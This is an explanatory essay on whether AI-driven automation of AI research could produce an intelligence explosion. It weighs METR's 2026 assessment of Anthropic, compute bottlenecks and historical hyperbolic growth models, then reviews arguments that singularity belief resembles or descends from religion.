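Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure well. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. The true gain may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most tended to drop out of the trial.

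METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

A true figure of 10 rather than 3.5 would be mixed evidence for an explosion. It would mean that AI had automated far more of the work than most outsiders thought, but also that Anthropic needed ten times the labour to get twice the progress, so each further increase in labour might add little progress.

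### Tasks that a computer can check

METR published a second set of measurements on 20 November, this time of public models. Its original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the chart, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. This measure would point to a runaway only if the doubling time kept shrinking.

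According to the second half of the report's title, these abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had to add tasks that would take people far longer than its original ones, and it also added more open-ended tasks. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Ord's doubt about abilities that a computer can't check. Choosing a research direction is one of them, since success may take months to confirm.

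AI agents have shown a similar weakness when they attempt whole research projects. In one test they wrote 117 papers, none of which was good enough for a leading venue to accept.

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different test in July. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer them, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both attempts. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team rightly presents this as early evidence from two case studies. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to persuade that another approach was as good as theirs.

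These failures are consistent with METR's assessment. If AI does the engineering and a person decides what to try, that person can test many more ideas in a month, so research can go twice as fast even though the AI would make poor choices on its own. But the models of an explosion described earlier assume that AI can do research about as well as a person, so that better AI adds to every part of the workforce. As long as people choose the questions, research is limited by how many good choices they can make in a day.

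Measuring that bottleneck would require knowing which parts of the job AI has taken over. In a first attempt, Epoch AI divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and scored each from 0 to 5 by how far it thinks current AI automates the task. Repeating this every few months would show whether the unautomated part is shrinking.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that even the successes look much smaller outside tests. Naam compares time horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the horizon is the length of tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's.

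A 33-fold gap is large, but if it stayed constant it would mean only a delay of about 20 months, at one doubling every four months. Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. If that continues, METR's curve will become a steadily worse guide to research work, but the evidence so far covers only four months at one company.

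### Whether AI caused the acceleration

AI research can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. In late 2024 developers introduced reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI studied four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The data best fit a separate trend for reasoning models, with a one-off jump in performance followed by growth two to three times as fast as that of other models. Coding agents were still too weak at the time to explain the acceleration.

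The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in November 2026, suspects that METR has measured the same speedup at Anthropic that OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If AI agents had added a second acceleration to the first, the industry's best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. On this view, the simplest explanation is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

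This is the best alternative to METR's account, and it would also help to explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR accepts part of it. It thinks other factors helped to start the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes the pace in October 2026 mainly to AI. A speed-up could begin with a better training method and then continue because AI has taken over more of the work. Cotra's reason to expect this is that a faster pace uses up ideas faster and needs more labour to sustain it. But OpenAI's models kept up their own faster pace after 2024, when agents could supply little of that labour, which weakens Cotra's argument at least over a year or so.

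Others have suggested that a single very good model, Anthropic's Mythos, explains most of what METR saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and no other change in pace. The unreleased models in METR's data rule out a single step, because they keep improving faster than the old trend. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. An acceleration of 1.6 would still be large, but it would lead to a rather different forecast from 1.9.

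More data should help settle this. If reasoning training is the whole explanation, Anthropic's pace should now hold steady, as OpenAI's did. If AI labour is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models get better at research.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. A company that could suddenly run a million automated researchers would still have the same number of chips for their experiments. Whether this stops an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can largely get round the shortage by designing better experiments or choosing more carefully among ideas. If σ is below 1, having much more labour is of little use without more computing power, and vice versa.

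Take Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, and keep the number of chips fixed. The table gives the speed of research relative to today's:

| Increase in labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 35 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 times | 318 | 45 | 2.2 |

The columns are almost the same at first, so a company that had just doubled its research labour could not tell from its progress which of the three applied to it. By the time labour has risen a hundredfold, the difference between them determines whether there is an explosion. If σ is 0.5, research with a fixed stock of chips can never go more than 2.2 times as fast, however many AI researchers the company runs.

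A doubling of speed fits more than one of these columns. It could come from about 3.5 times as much labour with σ at 1, as Kwa calculates, or from ten times as much with σ at 0.5. In the second case, Anthropic would already be near the limit of what its present chips allow. Cotra gets to tenfold by a different route and expects the gains to continue, so the table is not a finding about Anthropic. But it does show that a bottleneck in computing power would also produce large self-reported gains in labour combined with modest gains in progress.

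Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their two statistical models gave opposite results. In the simpler one, labour and computing power were substitutes, which leaves room for an intelligence explosion. The other accounted for the need to run frontier experiments on ever larger AI models. In that one, the two inputs were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold back progress. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

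The METR assessment gives some new evidence on whether computing power is a bottleneck. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that only labour has accelerated, while computing power has kept growing at its old rate. Under a strict bottleneck, progress should hardly have changed, so if AI labour sped it up by a factor of about two, the strict version is wrong. Davidson thinks a milder bottleneck that takes effect later was always more plausible, and METR's figures do not rule it out. The argument also depends on METR being right that AI labour caused the acceleration. If most of it came from better training methods, Anthropic's progress so far is only a weak test of the bottleneck.

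Researchers have some ways round the shortage. The research organisation Forethought expects an explosion driven by software alone to be slowed, but not necessarily prevented, by the limited number of experiments a company can run at once and the months it takes to train each new generation. Better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips and finish each generation sooner. Davidson cautions that some improvements may appear only in very large models, so small experiments would never find them.

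The supply of chips is also growing. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula speeds up research by a factor of 1.6 each year even with no change in labour. Over two years, an eightfold rise in computing power and a 3.5-fold rise in researchers' productivity would together make research about five times as fast. So even if chips limit the loop, that limit keeps rising as long as companies can afford to buy more of them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though the details are redacted.

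### A one-off speed-up, a steady acceleration or a runaway

If AI took over nearly all AI research in 2027, that would not settle whether an intelligence explosion follows. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. One of their simplest methods assumes no acceleration beyond the recent pace of progress, and it still gives a date of July or September 2027. Davidson likewise treats early automation and an explosion as separate predictions, and thinks that METR's assessment is strong evidence for early automation and moderate evidence for an explosion.

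Davidson divides the loop into three links, and an explosion requires the whole chain to be strong enough:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** METR's assessment makes this link look much stronger than Davidson had thought, since a moderate rise in capability brought a big rise in labour.
- **From more labour to more effective research.** This is where computing power could get in the way. Davidson thinks the link is somewhat stronger than before.
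- **From more research to better AI.** Some of the recent speed-up came from progress simply getting easier, through reinforcement learning for example, so this link also looks slightly stronger.

The evidence is hard to dismiss entirely, because anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour has to explain the faster progress some other way, such as by research having become more productive. Even so, Davidson says a runaway "still could go either way".

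Anthropic's scores on the capability index have recently risen by about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading of METR's graph. If the ratio of 1.9 is right, the earlier rate was about 15. After a one-off jump, the scores would go back to rising by 15 points a year, though the unreleased models are already evidence against that. After a lasting change of pace, they would keep rising by 29. In a steady acceleration, they might rise by 29 points one year, 43 the next and 57 the year after. In a runaway, the pace might double after a year, again six months later, and again three months after that.

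All of these except the simple jump look much alike in the first year. Applying METR's confidence interval to the old rate of 15 points a year gives a range of about 23 to 43 points, so even a 50 percent increase on the present pace would only reach the top of that range. The benchmarks may also stop measuring improvement before the pattern becomes clear, because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of them.

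More months of scores would make it possible to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a continuing acceleration. But even a clear acceleration might not be a runaway, because computing power is also growing and could be what speeds up progress. Davidson's test is whether progress would keep accelerating if computing power were held constant, and no leading company is likely to run that experiment. The closest substitute is an estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach the same level of capability. METR saw such estimates at Anthropic but could not publish them.

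## Fitting one curve to all of human history

A year of benchmark scores is too short to show whether AI progress is accelerating uncontrollably. Records of population and output cover thousands of years. People who doubt the singularity often appeal to them, but other writers have used them to predict one. Henry Adams was among the first. Fisher and Severini describe how he extended his law of acceleration from coal and technology to "Thought", which he believed advanced as regularly as a body in motion. In 1960, researchers at the University of Illinois used better data to predict a date within two years of Adams's, which was 2025, and they could suggest a cause for the trend, which he could not.

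### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

The physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted this equation to them:

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The .87 stands for 13 November. As that date approaches, the denominator shrinks to zero and the population goes to infinity. The numerator, 179 billion, is the population one year before that date. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

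The exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. But the equation fit the historical estimates well, typically missing them by about 7 percent. The three researchers calculated that Napoleon, using only the population figures of his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years.

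The table compares the equation's predictions with the actual population, in billions. The last column shows a forecast that assumes steady growth of 2 percent a year from 1960.

| Year | Equation | Actual population | 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 9.8 |

For about thirty years, the equation underestimated the world's population. As late as 1987, *Science* published a follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", one of several that Stuart Umpleby lists. The real population began to fall below the equation's predictions around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). It is now about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

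The model's forecasts were roughly correct for three decades, but this early success provides almost no evidence about the singularity. A forecast of steady 2 percent growth, which never leads to infinity, was more accurate over the same period, and the two curves separate clearly only after 2000.

### Why the equation fitted, and what broke it

Von Foerster and his colleagues started from a difference between people and other animals. In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, and growth slows. People can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population may get better at feeding itself. More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people. If that is right, the growth rate rises with the size of the population:

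growth rate = s × population^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. This is the same as the growth equation for AI, with r equal to 1 + B, so any B above 0 leads to infinity at a definite date. The 1960 equation has a B of about 1, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

The loop broke at its last step, where more food leads to more people. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The world population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Even if birth rates had not fallen, the equation would have failed decades later, because it would have required the population to double every six months, and a pregnancy takes nine months.

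Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population either, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported at the time. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth before the planet's finite resources did. Von Foerster's paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", or thermostat for population, and estimated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half. According to Mapping Ignorance, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Families made most of that change without a worldwide target.

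Rocha concludes more broadly that past data will fail to predict a system whose members adapt. That seems too strong as a general rule, since people were adapting throughout the two thousand years in which the curve fitted. The curve stopped fitting because a particular link in the feedback loop broke. Extending it to AI therefore requires explaining which link will close the loop again.

### Kremer and Roodman

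The economist Michael Kremer rebuilt von Foerster's idea as an economic model in 1993. In Kremer's model, each person has some chance of making a discovery that everybody can use. Discoveries let the same land support more people. The population then grows until income per person is back at subsistence level, and the larger population makes discoveries faster, which speeds up growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Kremer fitted the model to population estimates going back a million years and got a B of 1.22.

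Kremer also looked for evidence that larger populations cause faster technological progress. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the rest of the world. When Europeans arrived thousands of years later, the regions that could support more people had more advanced technology, and Tasmania, the smallest, had the simplest. This is a better test than fitting another curve because it compares places with different population sizes over the same period. But it covers only four regions, which also differed in their crops and animals.

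Kremer's model fails after about 1960 for the same reason as von Foerster's. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* did not find this mysterious, since models of early growth usually stop working at some point. The commenter also noted that Kremer had adjusted his model to allow for richer people having fewer children.

David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to get round the problem by modelling economic output instead. Output growth has slowed less than population growth, and output may be a better measure of the capacity to innovate. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, which rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, hoping they would make infinity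 only a possibility, but the model still put the probability that output would never explode at about 1 in 10^69. The best estimate of B was 0.55, lower than Kremer's but still well above 0, and the median date for infinity was 2047, give or take 16 years.

That tiny probability holds only if the model is correct, and Roodman does not believe the model's prediction of infinity. Inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinitely many steps before 2047, much as a minimum generation time does in Ord's work on AI. Adding natural resources that the economy can use up turned the model's explosion into a collapse. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that if growth explodes, AI is the most plausible cause.

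This view rests on an economic argument as well as a curve. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If all four inputs double, output quadruples, because twice as much labour and capital is working with technology that is twice as good. The economy can now invest four times as much, so it adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because output is invested in better technology.

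Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, unaffected by the rest of the economy. They predict steady growth largely because they assume it. Roodman adds that steady growth is hard to explain, since US output per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820 even though US population growth has fallen to a quarter of its earlier rate. The usual forecast, that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, fits the recent record, but its theoretical basis is weaker than it may seem.

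The fall in birth rates does not settle whether AI could make growth accelerate again. Richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people, but companies can turn it into chips that run AI researchers. If those researchers can replace human ones, extra output will again lead to more ideas, even without a rise in the birth rate. There is no historical example of this, so past growth can't show whether AI researchers can replace human ones.

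Recent growth is evidence against the date of 2047. Roodman's simplest fit, a straight line on a graph with suitably stretched axes, puts world output at $500 trillion ten years before the infinity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, and the rest of the line can be worked out from those two points. In 2019 the line is close to the true level of output but rising by 6.4 percent a year, while the real economy had doubled over the previous 19 years, growing about 3.7 percent a year. By 2026 the line reaches about $133 trillion. If the world has grown by 3 percent a year since 2019, the real figure is about $90 trillion. A curve with the same B that matched growth of 3 percent today would put the infinity in the 2080s, and if growth stayed at 3 percent, that date would become a year later every year.

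### Garfinkel's objections

Ancient output figures are mostly guesses. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the assumed cost of staying alive. McEvedy and Jones wrote in *Atlas of World Population History*, a widely used source of population estimates, that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Because most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, estimates of output before then largely reflect estimates of population. Kremer's fit to population and Roodman's fit to output are therefore not independent evidence for the same pattern.

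Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objects both to this data and to the choice of curve. Even if the numbers are roughly right, they may fit a different pattern, in which growth was slow for a very long time and rose in a few distinct jumps, above all during the Industrial Revolution. If the smooth curve is right, growth speeds up because of size alone and will keep speeding up. If growth rose in jumps, each jump had its own causes, and the next could be centuries away or never come.

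The ancient record can hardly distinguish smooth growth from sudden bursts. Roodman's first two data points are for 10,000 and 5,000 BCE, so they give only the average growth over those 5,000 years, all of which could have come in a single burst.

Much of the argument between Garfinkel and Roodman concerned B. Garfinkel tested whether B is 1, meaning that the growth rate rises in direct proportion to size, and rejected it. Roodman replied that this was the wrong test, because any B above 0 still leads to infinity. He is right about the mathematics, but his reply doesn't address the poor quality of the data. Nor is a single B above 0 evidence for a smooth curve if a few jumps would produce the same estimate.

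Roodman's own test of his model partly supports Garfinkel. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to some date and used it to predict the next data point. If the model were right, the actual figures should have been scattered across the predicted range with no pattern. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predicted range, and the last four figures, all since 1990, were low. Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. He thinks it is impossible to be sure whether the slower recent growth is a pause or the end of the acceleration.

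On other plots, the Industrial Revolution looks ordinary. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) mentions a graph of doubling time against the size of the world economy on which it falls almost perfectly on trend, though the page calls this analysis very crude. This is partly because growth rates in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* span five orders of magnitude, and on a graph that fits them all, growth of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent lie close together. The difference is enormous for people living through it, since over a century an economy grows more than sevenfold at 2 percent a year and less than threefold at 1 percent.

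The date of the infinity also depends on which curve is chosen. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a doomsday around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well if the exponent in von Foerster's equation rises from 0.99 to 1.17. A sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit on resources and finds a reasonable fit with no doomsday. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which is sympathetic to the idea of accelerating growth, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit. Garfinkel's objections support that verdict, since they show that the smooth curve is unproven but not that growth will stay as it is.

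### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had already built a model with jumps, and it predicts an even more dramatic future than Roodman's. In a paper from 2000, he described two million years of output as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. It doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era.

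Each mode grows exponentially, so none reaches infinity in finite time. Growth accelerates because new modes take over. Roodman explains that in one version of the model, all the modes were already present two million years ago and are added together. The fastest began so small that nobody could have noticed it until recently, when it outgrew the others.

Growth became about 280 times faster with the change from hunting to farming, and about 60 times faster with the change from farming to industry. If a new growth mode brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's original figures differed somewhat and suggested a doubling time of days. The economy had grown by a factor of a few hundred during each earlier mode before the next one appeared. From this Hanson inferred that another might arrive within a century, though he considered the inference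 weak.

Two speed-ups are very few to generalise from. Even on the generous assumption that they are random draws from a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard 90 percent prediction interval for the next one runs from growth about 30 times slower to more than 500,000 times faster. Counting an earlier transition, such as the evolution of larger brains, would add one more case, but it would mean comparing economic growth with biological change.

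The timing of the next growth mode is no more certain, because describing history as a series of modes doesn't explain why a new one starts or show what signs would precede it. An observer in 1700 who knew only about hunting and farming would have had a single transition to reason from, and could not have predicted industry or its pace.

Still, the two transitions did happen, and that is more informative than the calculation about three weeks or three months. Someone in 1700 who ruled out a new mode because growth had been slow for thousands of years would have been wrong. Hanson's model is good evidence that a long steady period can end, but poor evidence about when the present one will end or what would follow. As AI Impacts notes, the model also changes the forecast for the period before any new transition. A smooth curve implies that growth should already be speeding up, whereas under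 growth modes it can stay at 3 percent until a new mode begins.

### Kurzweil, Modis and the problem of ceilings

Many critics of such forecasts reply that nothing grows forever. A new technology typically follows an S-curve, spreading slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis made this argument against Ray Kurzweil, who had drawn on lists of historical milestones that Modis had compiled. Kurzweil saw the milestones arriving ever faster. Modis fitted an S-curve to the same kind of data and concluded that change was close to its fastest and would soon slow down.

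Kurzweil agreed that individual technologies level off, but he argued that each gives way to another, so that the S-curves form a cascade in which every curve is steeper than the last. Fisher and Severini describe the result as constant exponential growth. Showing that one kind of chip has reached its limit therefore does not count against his argument. But the cascade continues only if a successor always arrives in time, and his law was supposed to establish that one always will.

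Modis had the opposite problem, as his forecast for the internet shows. In the mid-2000s he fitted S-curves to the number of internet users and concluded that rapid growth was coming to an end. About one person in six was online then, and roughly three in four are today, far above the ceiling he expected.

The failure has a mathematical cause, which is that early data are a poor guide to where growth will level off, or whether it will. Take three quantities that all start at 1 and at first grow by about 65 percent a year. One grows exponentially without limit, and the others have ceilings of 1,000 and 100. After four years they are at 7.4, 7.3 and 6.9, and with errors as large as those in von Foerster's fit, nobody could tell them apart. After ten years they are at 148, 129 and 60. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to the early data has already assumed that growth will level off.

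The assumption is safer when something other than the curve sets the ceiling. The number of people online cannot exceed the number of people alive, so Modis could have known in 2005 that internet use would not outpace population growth forever, though not when it would slow down. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI capability. Computing has physical limits, but they may be too far beyond present machines to affect a forecast for the next ten years.

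## The singularity read as a religious belief

Kurzweil places his cascade of S-curves within a history of the whole universe. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he divides that history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the awakening of the universe. The singularity belongs to the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns ordinary matter into something that thinks. Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, adds that Kurzweil thinks other parts of the universe may already have had their own singularities, and that if those regions met, they could create a new universe in which intelligence might expand for ever.

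Data about microchips could not support all of the predictions made about the singularity. Scholars of religion have noticed that these predictions closely resemble much older accounts of the end of the world, and some critics conclude that belief in the singularity is religious.

People who call the singularity a religious belief may mean that the idea resembles one, that it descends from one, or that it does for believers what a religion does. A researcher can show resemblance by comparing the singularity with religious beliefs, provided that not many secular ideas have the same features. Descent requires historical evidence that the people who developed the idea took it from religion, perhaps without noticing. To show that the idea functions as a religion, a researcher has to study believers to find out what they get from it.

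### Geraci's three marks

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, makes the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identifies three marks of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) looks for the same marks in the popular books of Kurzweil and of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University.

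Both writers are alienated from the human body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thought, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death. Both also describe a new world. Moravec expects robots to give humanity an easy life, which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden. Moravec then expects machine intelligence to spread across space and leave thinking matter behind it, which he calls the Mind Fire.

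People will get new bodies by copying their minds into machines, a process known as uploading. They will live in robots at first and then in virtual worlds, where a simulated body is enough. With enough computing power, they could even bring back the dead as near-perfect simulations. Moravec and Kurzweil count such a copy as the same person because they think a person is a pattern of brain activity, not a particular body.

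All three marks fit, and Kurzweil does little to hide the likeness to religion. He has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion. He and Moravec also treat the outcome as inevitable, much as apocalyptic writers treat God's plan.

Crockford points out that Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers thought the present world was evil, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil think it is ignorant and inadequate. Ancient readers of the Book of Revelation expected God to defeat the wicked who made them suffer. Moravec and Kurzweil have no such enemy, and in their account evolution brings about the new world. Even the writers Geraci groups with them disagree about bodies. Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to keep theirs and add computers to their brains.

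The likeness to religion mostly disappears with a forecaster such as Tom Davidson. In his analysis of METR's visit to Anthropic, Davidson asks only whether each link in the self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain an explosion. He doesn't mention the misery of having a body, or promise paradise or uploading. He doesn't treat a runaway as inevitable either, since he thinks it may or may not happen. Chalmers likewise defines a singularity without referring to salvation.

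Davidson still shares with the Book of Revelation the thought that the present order might soon end. That is enough to meet a broad definition of apocalyptic belief, but the same definition would also cover a geologist who warns that a volcano is about to bury a town.

Crockford's own category, technological millenarianism, is broad in this way. It is the belief that new technology will either bring a golden age or destroy humanity. The hopeful version resembles postmillennialism, the Christian view that people can build the thousand-year kingdom gradually through their own work. The fearful version is closer to what most people mean by an apocalypse. Crockford's examples include the eugenics movement and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, which about 250 people in the United States had undergone by 2014. Another is Nick Bostrom, who, as Crockford reports,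 rejects predictions of a singularity and is interested only in machine superintelligence. The category is useful for tracing a theme through history, but it includes cryonics, Kurzweil and one of Kurzweil's critics, so knowing that a forecaster belongs to it tells us little about the forecast.

Resemblances are also easy to find when one looks for them. *Prompts and Prayers* (Chereș, Groza and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,051 Reddit posts and comments and found many religious themes, such as AI as a god, a saviour or the Antichrist. But the texts were collected by searching for phrases like "worship AI" and "pray to AI", so the results show what religious talk about AI is like, not how common it is. The paper also compares a prompt to a prayer because both are requests for guidance, but that description fits a question to a librarian equally well.

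### Three possible ancestors

In his 2010 article, Geraci also makes the stronger claim that belief in transcendent machines and uploading is "the result of" widespread Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs. Almost all the popular writers he discusses reject the God of the Bible, so he must mean that they grew up in a culture full of stories about the end of the world, and that these stories, rather than their own faith, shaped what they expected from machines.

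To test this, Geraci compares the West with Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and some people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura built in 1928. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the Buddha-nature, or the potential for buddhahood, although he doubts anyone can be sure they will ever become conscious. In these examples, people see robots as a sacred part of the existing world and don't expect them to end it.

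This is the right kind of evidence because it tests whether the expectation changes with the religious background. But it covers only two cultures, which also differ in their industries, films and histories. Geraci chose examples that illustrate the contrast and did not count how many people in each country expect a singularity. The comparison makes some religious influence plausible, especially on the promise of immortality, but it does not show that the argument for an intelligence explosion came from religion.

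Henry Farrell traces the belief to a different source, science fiction. His 2023 essay for *The Economist*, *The Singularity is Nigh!*, describes AI's optimists and its "doomers" as rival cults that science fiction produced by accident. Their founding text is Vinge's 1993 essay, which left open whether the future would be delightful or awful. Kurzweil developed the hopeful possibility, while the fearful one inspired Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose "rationalist" movement set out to improve human reasoning and prevent AI from destroying humanity. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi later argued that the singularity had begun with the Industrial Revolution.

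Farrell's best evidence is the language the two camps use. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" repeats "we believe" 113 times and lists patron saints. The first saint listed claims to have founded effective accelerationism, a self-described "meta-religion" that puts its faith in a "technocapital Singularity". Farrell compares this with the religion of progress that the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed two centuries ago, under a 21-member Council of Newton. That religion later split into feuding sects.

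The essay explains the quarrel between Yudkowsky and Andreessen well. They disagree about almost everything except the enormous importance of what is coming, as rival heirs to one prophecy would. But its history of the intelligence explosion starts too late, since Good published the argument 28 years before Vinge's essay. Science fiction may have been involved even then, though. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) notes that Good advised his readers to take science fiction seriously.

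The third proposed ancestor is eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the values behind much of the race to build artificial general intelligence are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racist and ableist attitudes survive among those pursuing this goal, who use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of general intelligence.

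TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping beliefs and movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, they involve enhancing human beings, expecting superhuman AI, spreading new kinds of minds into space, reasoning more clearly, making charity more effective, and caring about the distant future.

Brennan accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without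 accepting transhumanism.

Globaia partly defends the TESCREAL paper in a note, saying that its claim is about the ideologies that drive the AI race and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to those ideologies. This answers Brennan's complaint about individuals, but it also makes the thesis harder to test, because an engineer who has never heard of cosmism no longer counts as evidence against it.

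Crockford independently gives some support to the link between eugenics and hopes of perfection. In the nineteenth century, John Humphrey Noyes matched couples in the Oneida Community, a religious colony in New York State, to breed physically and spiritually better people. Anyone who hopes to edit embryos' genes to produce cleverer children is open to the comparison. It applies less obviously to Good's argument, which concerns machines designing machines rather than human breeding.

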